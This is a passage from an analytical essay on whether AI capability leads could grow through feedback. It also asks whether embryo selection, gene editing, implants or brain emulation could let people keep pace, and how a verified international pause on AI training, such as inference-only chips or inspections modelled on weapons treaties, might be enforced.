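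All the values in the table are above 1 because the calculation attributes the whole speed-up to feedback. If better tools or management raised *c* once, φ could be 1 or lower. When φ is below 1 and computing power grows at a steady rate *n*, capability eventually grows at *n*/(1 − φ), as described earlier. If automation raised φ from 0.5 to 0.75, this rate would double from 2*n* to 4*n* and then stay there. A leader who had been twice as capable as a follower four months behind would become four times as capable, and the ratio would stop growing.

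The evidence therefore fits values of φ from somewhat below 1 to about 1.5, so it does not establish that φ is above 1. But weak feedback is less plausible than it was before METR's visit, because AI now seems to account for most of a large increase in the pace of research at a leading company.

Even a φ of 1.2 would not guarantee a growing lead. If capability rises tenfold a year, the feedback would double a small lead, measured on a log scale, about every 18 months. Followers could cancel this by copying fast enough to halve the lead in the same time if there were no feedback. No measurement of how fast followers copy is precise enough to show whether they already do this.

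Later measurements could distinguish these possibilities. If φ is 1.2, the growth rate should double again once capability has risen another 32-fold, which would take at most 18 months if capability were already rising tenfold a year. If the speed-up came from a one-off improvement, Anthropic's pace should stay near its new level. METR could test this by repeating its assessment in 2027, using the same index and including unreleased models. It would also need similar access to other companies to learn whether the leader was pulling away or all the companies were accelerating together.

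## Whether enhanced people could keep pace with machines and with one another

People could try to keep up with AI by improving their own minds. They might select embryos, edit genes, connect electronics to the brain or emulate brains on computers. These methods differ in how much they could raise intelligence, and even more in how long they would take.

### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually gives a couple several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. If the parents implant the embryo with the highest score, the average gain over a random choice is

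gain = *m* × *s*.

Here *m* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The other factor, *s*, is the spread among siblings that the score can predict. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and siblings have about half the genetic variance of the whole population. If the score explains a share *R*² of the variation in IQ, then

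*s* = 15 × √(*R*²/2).

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) took *s* to be 7.5 points, so choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 points. A score would have to explain half of all variation in IQ to achieve this, and no score explains nearly that much.

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues used an existing genetic score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in IQ among 919 young Greek men. At that accuracy, *s* is 2.2 points and the expected gain from choosing among ten embryos is 3.4 points. To check the theory, they paired the men's genomes at random and simulated ten children for each of 500 pairs. The average gain for the best-scoring child was about 3 points. With five embryos, the typical number in an IVF cycle, it was about 2.5. The two papers' figures differ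 so much almost entirely because they are based on different predictors.

Individual couples also can't count on the average gain. Karavani and colleagues considered average parents using a much better score, one that explained 15 per cent of the variation. The child's IQ would still probably be between 88 and 125, with about a one in four chance of being below 100. Some embryos also fail to implant, and some pregnancies end in miscarriage. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, allows for these losses and puts the feasible gain at 0.39 or 0.68 points, depending on the group of patients.

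For comparison, average IQ scores rose without embryo selection for much of the twentieth century, by about 3 points a decade according to *SRG 4*, another reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

### Better predictors and companies' claims

*Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* reports that the main public score for intelligence still explains only about 5 per cent of the variation among adults. Other scores have explained up to 11 per cent of the variation in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. But part of that predictive power comes from differences between families, such as wealth, which don't help in choosing between two embryos with the same parents. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* tested this with 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins. According to King's College London's *What do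 polygenic scores really predict*, the study found that such family differences matter significantly for cognitive and educational results.

Sibling studies also suggest a limit to what embryo selection can achieve. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that the best possible polygenic score of this type would explain 14 per cent of the variation in IQ, so selecting from ten embryos would add about 6 points. By comparison, when one person takes an IQ test twice, a month apart, the two results differ by 8 points on average.

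The developers of one commercial score claim slightly more. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings, they found that a difference of one standard deviation in the score went with a difference of 0.355 standard deviations on a short reasoning test. By the formula above, that implies a gain of just under 6 points from ten embryos. The developers then corrected for how badly short tests measure ability and added a second sample, which raised the figure to about 0.45 and the gain to about 7 points. The correction makes sense in principle, because parents care about ability, not test errors. But the developers keep their method secret to protect their product, so outsiders cannot verify how well the score predicts ability.

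Before the correction, the company's figure is close to the critic's upper limit. The company and the critic therefore both expect a gain of less than half a standard deviation, even with ten healthy embryos, which few couples have.

Polygenic embryo screening is not standard care, and professional societies warn that it is not ready, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a May 2026 review. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, from September 2026, adds that researchers have not fully tested polygenic scores in embryos. Selecting for intelligence may also bring unwanted traits. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* reports a genetic correlation between higher IQ and the risks of anorexia and autism.

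### More embryos, or more rounds

Spending more on ordinary embryo selection brings diminishing returns. At the 2016 price of about $200 per embryo, testing a thousand embryos instead of ten would cost $200,000 instead of $2,000 but only about double the gain. Even an advocate's figures in *How to Make Superbabies* rise only from 6 points with ten embryos to 10.5 with a hundred and 11.5 with two hundred. The loop between wealth and intelligence that Hibbard described would therefore soon stall if it relied on this method.

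Repeated selection could produce much larger gains. *Iterated embryo selection* describes a process in which a laboratory picks the best embryos, turns their cells into eggs and sperm, combines these to make new embryos, and picks again. Several generations of selection could take less time than one child takes to grow up. If each round added 11.5 points, five rounds would add about 58. With the score that Karavani and colleagues used, they would add about 17. Both figures assume that the spread among embryos stays the same, although selection would gradually reduce it. Scientists would also be using the score far outside the range of the people they derived it from.

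The main obstacle to repeated embryo selection is making human eggs and sperm reliably from stem cells. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guesses that repeated selection would cost between $1 million and $100 million and might not be feasible for decades. Shulman and Bostrom expected simple selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, but thought that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow very large changes.

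### Editing genes

Gene editing could in theory add variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He was trying to make them resistant to HIV, not more intelligent. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare metabolic disease with an edit they had designed for him alone. They aimed it at his liver, so he should not pass the change on to his children.

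Success with such diseases is weak evidence that gene editing could raise intelligence. One faulty gene can cause a metabolic disease, whereas thousands of variants each have a tiny effect on IQ. A polygenic score can also predict IQ just as well from variants that don't affect it but are usually inherited with variants that do. Editing the ones that don't affect IQ would not raise it.

Suppose scientists did know the right variants, and each edit added 0.1 points and had a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm. A hundred edits would add 10 points, but the chance of at least one serious harm would be 63 per cent. Editing would have to become far safer before a sensible parent accepted it for this purpose.

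### Implants that restore what people have lost

Brain–computer interfaces have had their clearest successes with patients who could not move or speak. In 2023 researchers at Stanford implanted electrodes in a woman whose illness had made her speech unintelligible, and decoded her attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150, so the device restored part of an ability that most people already have.

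A few experiments come closer to enhancement. In 2018 researchers in the United States worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in place for medical reasons. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps to form memories, while the patients did a memory task. When the researchers played back the patterns from each patient's successful attempts as electrical stimulation, results improved by about 35 per cent. Many people with epilepsy have memory problems, so better scores on one memory task are not evidence that an implant would make a healthy person more intelligent.

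Faster communication with computers would help healthy people less than its speed suggests. If a programmer spends a tenth of her time typing and reading, and the rest thinking, an instant connection would make her at most 11 per cent faster. For a larger gain, the computer would have to do some of the thinking. The combined system might then keep up with AI because it was mostly AI, which again raises the question of whether the person could still understand and overrule it.

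### How close brain emulation is

Emulation would remove the biological limit. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) requires an emulation to reproduce the causes of a brain's behaviour at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of her would recall the event or report that it could not.

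Researchers have to record a brain's activity, map its connections and build a working model from both. Mapping has advanced the most. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of a tiny worm and several adult fruit flies, and the cost has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and more complicated, so people have to spend longer correcting the mapping software's mistakes.

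Recording brain activity is further behind than mapping brain structure. Nobody has yet recorded every electrical pulse from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording to lag behind mapping in larger brains too, so scientists would have to infer what many neurons do from their structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do. Researchers also don't know which details a model can safely leave out, and most current models omit the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave.

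Large computer clusters have run simulations that approach the size of a human brain, though with greatly simplified neurons. This suggests that processing power is not the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so more money could speed up the field considerably, but researchers would still have to work out which details of the brain matter.

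### Speed and copying together

An emulation's two main advantages, speed and copying, multiply each other. Suppose a thousand problems each require ten years of training and one year of work. A thousand people could solve them in 11 years, but their training would take 10,000 person-years in total. An emulation running at 100 times human speed would finish its training in 37 days. Its owner could then make a thousand copies, and each would solve one problem in less than four days. All the problems would be solved in about six weeks, with only one mind having to train.

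Running emulations at high speed or in large numbers takes a great deal of hardware. An owner with enough for 1,000 emulations at human speed could instead run ten at 100 times human speed. The ten fast emulations would be better than the 1,000 at work that has to be done in sequence, but worse at work that can be divided.

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson imagines an economy built on such workers. He expects typical emulations to run about a thousand times faster than people, and the economy to double every month or so. Most emulations would descend from fewer than a thousand people, because employers would copy the most productive workers many times. Everyone else would need investments to live on.

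Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, adds that some emulations would have reason to act as a superorganism, a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Its owner could save a worker's state at its most alert, make a copy for each short task, and delete the copy an hour later. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold. An emulation that cared about its own survival would object, but a member of a superorganism would accept deletion because other members would carry on the work.

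The same willingness would help superorganisms improve, since copies that did worse in experiments would accept deletion. If competition had already pushed wages down to the cost of computing, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid other emulations for hardware. They might also accept heavy losses in war, because a victor that lost 90 per cent of its members could replace them by running new copies on captured hardware.

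Shulman's argument requires people who would agree to all this, or whose copies someone could train to agree. He cites a survey in which over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. People who hold that view might still refuse to be deleted several times a day. But employers would need only a few suitable volunteers, since each could be copied without limit.

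Emulation would let some descendants of human minds keep pace with machines, while most people stayed at their current level. A person would not think faster just because her copy did. Current mapping methods also require a dead, thinly sliced brain, so to keep pace this way she would have to die first and regard the copy as herself. The first emulations would probably form a new group far ahead of biological people. They might then fall behind AI systems, which engineers could design for a particular job without reproducing a whole human brain.

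### A generation against a few months

A child born from an embryo selected in 2027 might begin a research career around 2050. If AI companies replaced their best models every six months, they would release about 46 generations of models in that time. Even repeated selection in a laboratory would not avoid the wait, since the last embryo would still have to grow up.

A gain of 6 or 7 points would not let a person keep up with systems that improve this quickly, and a gain of 60 would arrive too late unless AI had almost stopped improving. Biological enhancement could matter more if a treaty held AI back for decades. Under a 20-year ban like the one Miotti proposed, children selected at the start would just be reaching adulthood when it ended. If the limit on AI instead rose with human abilities, as OpenAI suggests, these children would not raise it until they were adults.

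Enhanced people might still affect how safely others build AI. In *New Paper* (2013), MIRI, the institute that later drafted the treaty to halt AI development, considers whether repeated embryo selection would improve the chances of developing AI with safe goals before AI without them. More intelligent people might be wiser and more likely to succeed. But they might also speed up AI in general more than safety, because a large team can divide the work of building AI more easily than the work of making it safe. MIRI could not tell which effect would be larger.

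### Whether a hereditary class would form

Enhancement could open a gap between families even if it is too slow to close the one between people and machines. In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the biologist Lee Silver imagined a future United States in which a tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carried artificial genes and ran the economy, the media and the universities. They rarely married the "Naturals", and in time the two groups became separate species. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), feared that genetic differences would undermine the belief that all people share a nature that entitles them to equal rights. He acknowledged that a democracy might respond by using the same technology to enhance those at the bottom.

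The philosopher Allen Buchanan considers a permanent divide less likely. In *Better Than Human* (2011) he points out that literacy and computers are enhancements too, and that both spread far beyond their first users. Many enhancements make a person more useful to others, so governments have reason to subsidise them, as they subsidise schools. Where the market is too slow, he proposes that public institutions speed up the spread.

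Whether Silver or Buchanan is right depends largely on how gains build up and how fast other people get them. Suppose selection adds 6 points each generation, and children otherwise inherit the average of their parents' genetic advantages. The table shows the average gap, in IQ points, between the selecting families and everyone else.

| Generations | Selecting families marry outsiders | Selecting families marry one another | They marry one another, and everyone else follows a generation later |
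|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 30 | 6 |
| 10 | 12 | 60 | 6 |

If the families marry outsiders, each marriage halves the inherited advantage, and the gap never exceeds 12 points. Even at that gap, a randomly chosen outsider would outscore a randomly chosen member of these families more than a quarter of the time. A gap of 60 points would make this almost impossible, but it would take ten generations, or roughly 250 years, of selection and marriage within the group. The last column supports Buchanan, because a delay of one generation leaves everyone else only one generation's gain behind, however long the process continues. But the table assumes that each round adds the same amount. If the first families used their advantage to develop better methods and kept them to themselves, the gap could grow even though everyone else eventually received the older methods.

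A large gain in one generation would have a quicker effect. If 2 per cent of children gained 30 IQ points, they would make up about 71 per cent of everyone with an IQ above 145. If they gained only 3 points, they would make up less than 4 per cent. A 30-point gain might become possible with hundreds of embryos and a very accurate genetic score. Silver's fear is therefore much more plausible for methods that do not yet work than for the one that clinics can already use.

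Price is less of a barrier to simple embryo selection than to the advanced methods. Testing ten embryos cost about $3,500 on top of IVF in 2016, which a rich country could subsidise. At $1 million or more per attempt, repeated selection might at first be available only to the very rich.

Subsidies would not make everyone use the technology. IVF is uncomfortable, carries some health risks and often fails, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that probably no more than about 10 per cent of Americans would ever use it to select embryos. But opinion can change quickly. Shulman and Bostrom observe that most Americans opposed IVF until the first IVF baby was born, and then supported it. The scores also work considerably worse for people without European ancestry, so equal access would not bring equal gains until geneticists had studied other populations as thoroughly.

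Buchanan's comparison with literacy is also weaker for embryo selection because adults can learn to read but can't go back and select the embryo they grew from. People born before a genetic enhancement became cheap would live with the gap for the rest of their lives. Drugs and implants would spread more like literacy, since adults could start using them as prices fell.

Buchanan's argument also depends on governments gaining from more capable citizens. They would gain much less if AI took over most work, as Drago and Laine fear. Rich parents might keep buying enhancements for status or for their children's sake, but a family that had raised its IQ over ten generations might still have less influence than a neighbour who had bought more computers.

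## Whether a limit could be verified and kept

A country that has agreed to limit AI could gain by breaking the agreement in secret. If its government cares only about its own advantage, it will comply as long as

*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that others detect the cheating, *C* is what getting caught would cost the cheater, and *G* is the gain from cheating.

Suppose a secret training run would give a country a six-month lead, each month of lead is worth 5, and getting caught would cost 100 in sanctions and lost trade. The gain is 30, so the country complies if the chance of detection is above 30 per cent. For a 12-month lead, the gain is 60 and the chance of detection must be above 60 per cent. A 24-month lead is worth 120, which is more than the penalty, so even certain detection would not deter the country.

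Early detection helps because other countries can stop the run before it produces a lead. A cheater caught in time loses the 120 as well as the 100, so *C* is 220 and a 55 per cent chance of detection is enough. But if others find out only after the cheater has a decisive strategic advantage, *C* falls to almost zero.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how much time the other side would have. It considers Plan A, one of the international deals that Lifland favours, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Both countries would keep adding computers during the pause, so each year a secret project that started behind would need less time to reach the frozen frontier. If catching up took 12 months at the start of the pause and the project's hardware doubled every year, it would take about 11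 days after five years. The paper concludes that an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if the lead a cheater needs for a decisive advantage is long enough.

During a pause, inspectors might at first have more reason to worry about cheating by the leading country than by those behind it. The leader would already have the most advanced models, so its next successful one would put it further ahead. A follower would have to catch up first. ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind someone else, and a pause would leave them nothing new to follow.

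### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on how to use chips to enforce a pause in training frontier models. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus). Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Governments would monitor the old chips and then retire them. The pause would last about ten years. The researchers assume that the United States and China both want it, provided each can check on the other.

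The plan relies on how few companies can make advanced chips. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen write that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and that each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship. ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. *AI breakout time*, an essay on a similar scheme, adds that inspectors can trace a $400 million sale much more easily than a $40,000 one. A country that wanted to make its own machines would first have to master the optics and lasers, and inspectors could watch those industries too. Fithian says China has probably come closest to a complete supply chain of its own, but it can build only the second-best type of machine and still needs foreign parts.

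Inference and training make different demands on a chip. In inference, data passes forward through a model whose parameters stay fixed. In training, the computer also works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, adjusts the parameters, and repeats this a huge number of times. Chips used for training must store intermediate results, write new parameters and constantly exchange updates with thousands of other chips. An inference-only chip would restrict some of these operations. Its makers could also set it to run only models that had passed safety tests.

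The most restrictive version builds a single model's parameters permanently into the silicon. The Canadian company Taalas already designs such chips, and AMD has agreed to buy it, according to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*. Analysts quoted in the article doubt that many businesses will want them, because a chip tied to one model becomes obsolete when a better model appears. A pause in developing better models would remove much of that drawback.

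Inference-only chips could still help a cheater. Developers now improve reasoning models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Inference-only chips could generate the attempts, and the cheater would need training-capable chips only to update the model.

Replacing the old chips would take years, and until then inspectors would have to find the great majority of them and verify that none were training forbidden models. Fithian thinks this is feasible because AI chips are expensive equipment that leaves records of manufacture, sale and tax deductions. Any violation that mattered would also be large. By his estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. A cheater would have to divert a similar number from other work and pretend for months that the chips were still doing that work. He adds that all of China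 has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

The paper gives two main reasons why a pause could last a decade. First, factories would make no more training-capable chips, so the hardware available to a cheater would shrink over time, whereas under Plan A it would grow. Second, repetition would discourage cheating, as it can in the two-actor game. The paper also suggests internationally governed sites where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared work, so that a pause would hinder science less.

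Mint concedes that the pause might fail if the count of existing chips was too incomplete or if politicians lost patience. The companies with the best approved models could also become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. Mint says the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

### When training gets cheaper

If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would fall about 59,000-fold (3<sup>10</sup>) in ten years. A model that needed 100,000 chips at the start would then need two chips running for the same number of months. The table shows how many chips would be needed at different rates of progress.

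| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 410 | 2 |
| 2-fold | 3,100 | 98 |
| 1.5-fold | 13,000 | 1,700 |
| 1.25-fold | 33,000 | 11,000 |

In *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), Otto and Koopmanschap summarise their paper *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which estimates the size below which governments could no longer reliably stop a training run. The estimate is roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if the cheater does not actively hide the chips. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.) A cheater who did hide the chips could presumably use more of them without being stopped.

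If each of the 100,000 chips in the example did the work of one H100 and training efficiency tripled every year, the requirement would fall to the equivalent of 10,000 H100s in about two years. If each chip did the work of five H100s, this would take about three and a half years. For the requirement to stay above 10,000 H100-equivalents for ten years, efficiency could improve by no more than 26 per cent a year in the first case and 48 per cent in the second. A ten-year pause therefore depends on training methods improving far more slowly than they do now.

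The cheater would probably want a better model than the one everyone already had. If that took ten times as much computation, each of these dates would come about two years later at the threefold rate, so the inspectors would gain only a little time.

Progress in training methods might well slow during a pause. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so without large training runs, researchers could not easily tell which new methods were worth using. Companies would also have little reason to pay for research they could not sell. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured gain in efficiency since 2012 came from methods whose advantage grows with computing power, most importantly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Small models had improved much more slowly.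 A cheater with a few hundred chips might therefore benefit much less from new methods than the threefold figure suggests.

A pause would still leave very capable AI systems running, and people could ask them for better training methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore describes a treaty that would restrict research into such methods as well as large training runs. Nobody has tried to suppress a whole field of computer science worldwide, so there is no good estimate of how much this would reduce efficiency gains.

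### What inspectors would have to do

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to inspect. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a UN advisory board, points out that inspectors can measure a computer's speed and memory and count the devices it connects, and that few companies have enough hardware for frontier work. Under the treaty in *The Closing Window*, owners would move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory.

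As the number of chips needed to break the limit fell, inspectors would have to cover smaller clusters. Suppose they can search 1,000 sites a year. If 2,000 sites have enough chips, a hidden project has a 50 per cent chance of a visit in any year. If more efficient training raises the number of sites to 100,000, the chance drops to 1 per cent, and the penalty must be more than 100 times the gain to deter anyone. If inspectors also wrongly suspected one in a hundred of the innocent sites they searched, they would make about ten false accusations a year, and a government that wanted to leave the treaty could use any of them as an excuse.

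Finding the chips may be harder than Fithian suggests. *5G CATS* (2026) recounts how smugglers have evaded American export controls, which govern sales but do not verify where chips end up. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of a Californian server business, whom prosecutors accuse of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. About $1 billion of Nvidia chips, or 25,000 chips at $40,000 each, reportedly reached forbidden destinations in three months of 2025. In the cases that reached court, investigators used records to trace the chips, but only months or years after they had left. A treaty would need faster detection, for example through chips that report their own location.

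Research is harder to inspect than hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having inspectors look for new methods in training runs, check the training data, and look for forbidden research in the questions people ask AI models. These checks work only on chips the inspectors know about, so they can't stop people from developing and using better methods in a secret data centre. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor nearly every cluster that could run a capable model to be confident that nobody was using AI for forbidden research.

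They could also watch the researchers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside frontier AI companies and read their messages, work logs and code. Such inspectors could probably tell whether a company was letting AI do research on its own, which counting chips would not reveal. But they would also see the methods that each country most wants to keep secret from the other. If they took these methods home, the gap between the countries would shrink, which the leader would dislike but anyone worried about inequality between states might welcome.

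### Treaties on weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within a decade or so. More than 60 years later, nine countries had them. Many governments that could have built a bomb chose not to, some because an ally promised to protect them and others because they feared sanctions or a neighbour's response. South Korea and Taiwan gave up secret programmes under American pressure. South Africa dismantled six finished weapons before it joined the treaty in 1991.

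The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop every country from pursuing nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors in Iraq mostly visited sites the government had declared, and its weapons programme stayed hidden until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors later gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites. An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres would likewise miss hidden ones.

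The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the country's uranium and centrifuges so that Iran would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to produce enough material for one bomb. The delay was meant to give other governments time to respond. *AI breakout time* applies the same idea to AI chips. But a limit can fail even when verification works. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying.

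Two other treaties show how much inspection matters. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites this treaty as a precedent for AI because the rivals let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and the treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of building a forbidden missile. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing it. This carried little risk because *p* was close to zero.

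Nuclear treaties are good evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections, but weaker evidence that inspections could keep up with AI. Inspectors can count missiles and weigh uranium, and neither becomes 59,000 times more effective in a decade, as computing power used for AI might. Uranium also has few peaceful uses, while businesses want AI chips for many purposes.

### Heritable genome editing

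No treaty bans heritable genome editing worldwide, yet almost nobody has tried it. A 2020 survey led by Françoise Baylis found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly allowed it. When He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twins had been born from embryos he had edited, scientists around the world condemned him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime from 2021, with sentences of up to seven years. In the United States, Congress has repeatedly barred the drug regulator since 2015 from considering applications to try it.

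In May 2025 three organisations of gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable embryo editing. They objected mainly that it was not yet safe and that few families needed it, since nearly all couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can avoid doing so by testing their embryos. Scientists who need grants and licences also have a lot to lose and little to gain by breaking the rules against it. This restraint has begun to face commercial pressure. An American company, Preventive, raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

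He's case is only modest evidence that governments could catch cheaters, because he announced what he had done. It is better evidence that countries with very different governments can hold to the same limit without a treaty, as long as few people see much benefit in breaking it.

### Valuable technologies that people declined

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argues in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* that economic value doesn't make a technology unstoppable, because people often resist technologies that would benefit them. For example, American regulators stopped human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her other examples include human cloning, geoengineering and the genetic modification of people. Countries have mostly left the last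 of these alone, with no formal agreement to do so, even though it might make them more competitive.

She also questions whether AI is an arms race. If the winner is likely to lose control of its system, winning may not be worthwhile. In the earlier example, a 12-month lead was worth 60. Suppose the secret project also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster worth −500 to the cheater. The expected gain is then 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 500 = 4, and a 4 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter the cheater. If governments believed the risk was this large, inspections could be much weaker. A government that thought the risk was only 1 per cent would still expect to gain about 54 from cheating, so governments that disagree about the danger will also disagree about how much inspection they need.

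Grace's examples disprove the claim that nobody ever turns down a useful technology. They are less relevant to whether rivals would turn down a technology that one could use to defeat the other. A country without streptococcus vaccines loses lives, but its neighbours gain no power over it. Some of her cases also involved delays in rich countries that did not feel threatened.

Profit makes AI harder to resist than most of her examples. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026, with many of the commitments running for years. No fertility clinic has comparable sums at stake in edited embryos. Investors who have paid for future growth in AI will lobby against a pause.

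AI also has high military value, which armies can gain in small steps. Better AI can improve a country's drones, codebreaking and logistics a little each month, whereas a country either has a nuclear bomb or does not. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* cites the war in Ukraine, where cheap drones and AI-assisted targeting changed the fighting faster than any treaty could have regulated them. It concludes that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop its development.

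AI is easiest to control before training, when a cheater still needs a lot of hardware, and much harder to control once a dangerous model exists. A large data centre is easier to find than a few edited embryos, and its electricity use alone would attract attention. But a thief can copy a finished model onto a few disks and leave the original in place, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the owner's stock.

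### Where governments stand

Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, has agreed to a limit on AI capability. After the AI incidents and company appeals of September 2026, Nautilus reported that both countries had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 aimed to remove rules that slow American companies. It also recommended exploring ways for chips to verify their location, to keep them away from rivals. The same feature could help verify a treaty. A year later, the government was intervening more directly. Fortune (2026) described two months in which the administration restricted some frontier models and selectively released others, with few clear rules. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. The United States can evidently halt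 an American model within days, but doing so does not restrain foreign models.

China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, also from July 2025, called for international cooperation on AI safety through the United Nations, and the Chinese government proposed a world organisation for AI. The plan set no limit on AI capability. China and the United States had both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm but did not commit its signatories to any limit.

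The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a system that inspectors could use. Developers must notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and must then assess and reduce its risks, but they may still build it. The Netherlands has unusual influence over a hardwired pause because it decides whether ASML may export its chipmaking machines. With American encouragement, it has kept the most advanced ones out of China since 2019, which shows that a small country with such support can hold back a much larger one for years.

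Public support for slowing AI may be ahead of policy. An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, quoted in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent thought it was too slow. But most might not accept a pause that seemed to favour China. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes national regulation as more promising than international agreements, but says political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part of a hardwired pause, and that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could change what politicians consider reasonable.

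### Limiting AI but not enhancement, or enhancement but not AI

A limit on AI could probably survive continued biological enhancement, because a child selected as an embryo on the first day of a ten-year pause would be only nine when the pause ended. Brain emulation would be a greater threat, because a treaty that restricted the training of AI models might not cover a computer simulation of a person. If emulations became possible, someone could set a thousand copies of a talented computer scientist to work on more efficient training methods. A treaty meant to last several decades would therefore need to cover emulations.

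The reverse arrangement would ban enhancement while AI kept improving. Governments would have little reason to cheat, since embryo selection offers a few IQ points after a wait of two decades. Parents would have more reason to cheat and would be hard to catch. Gene editing can leave changes that are absent from both parents' DNA, but a selected embryo is one the couple could have conceived naturally. The child's genes therefore couldn't prove selection. Inspectors would have to rely on clinics' records, and parents could go to a clinic abroad.

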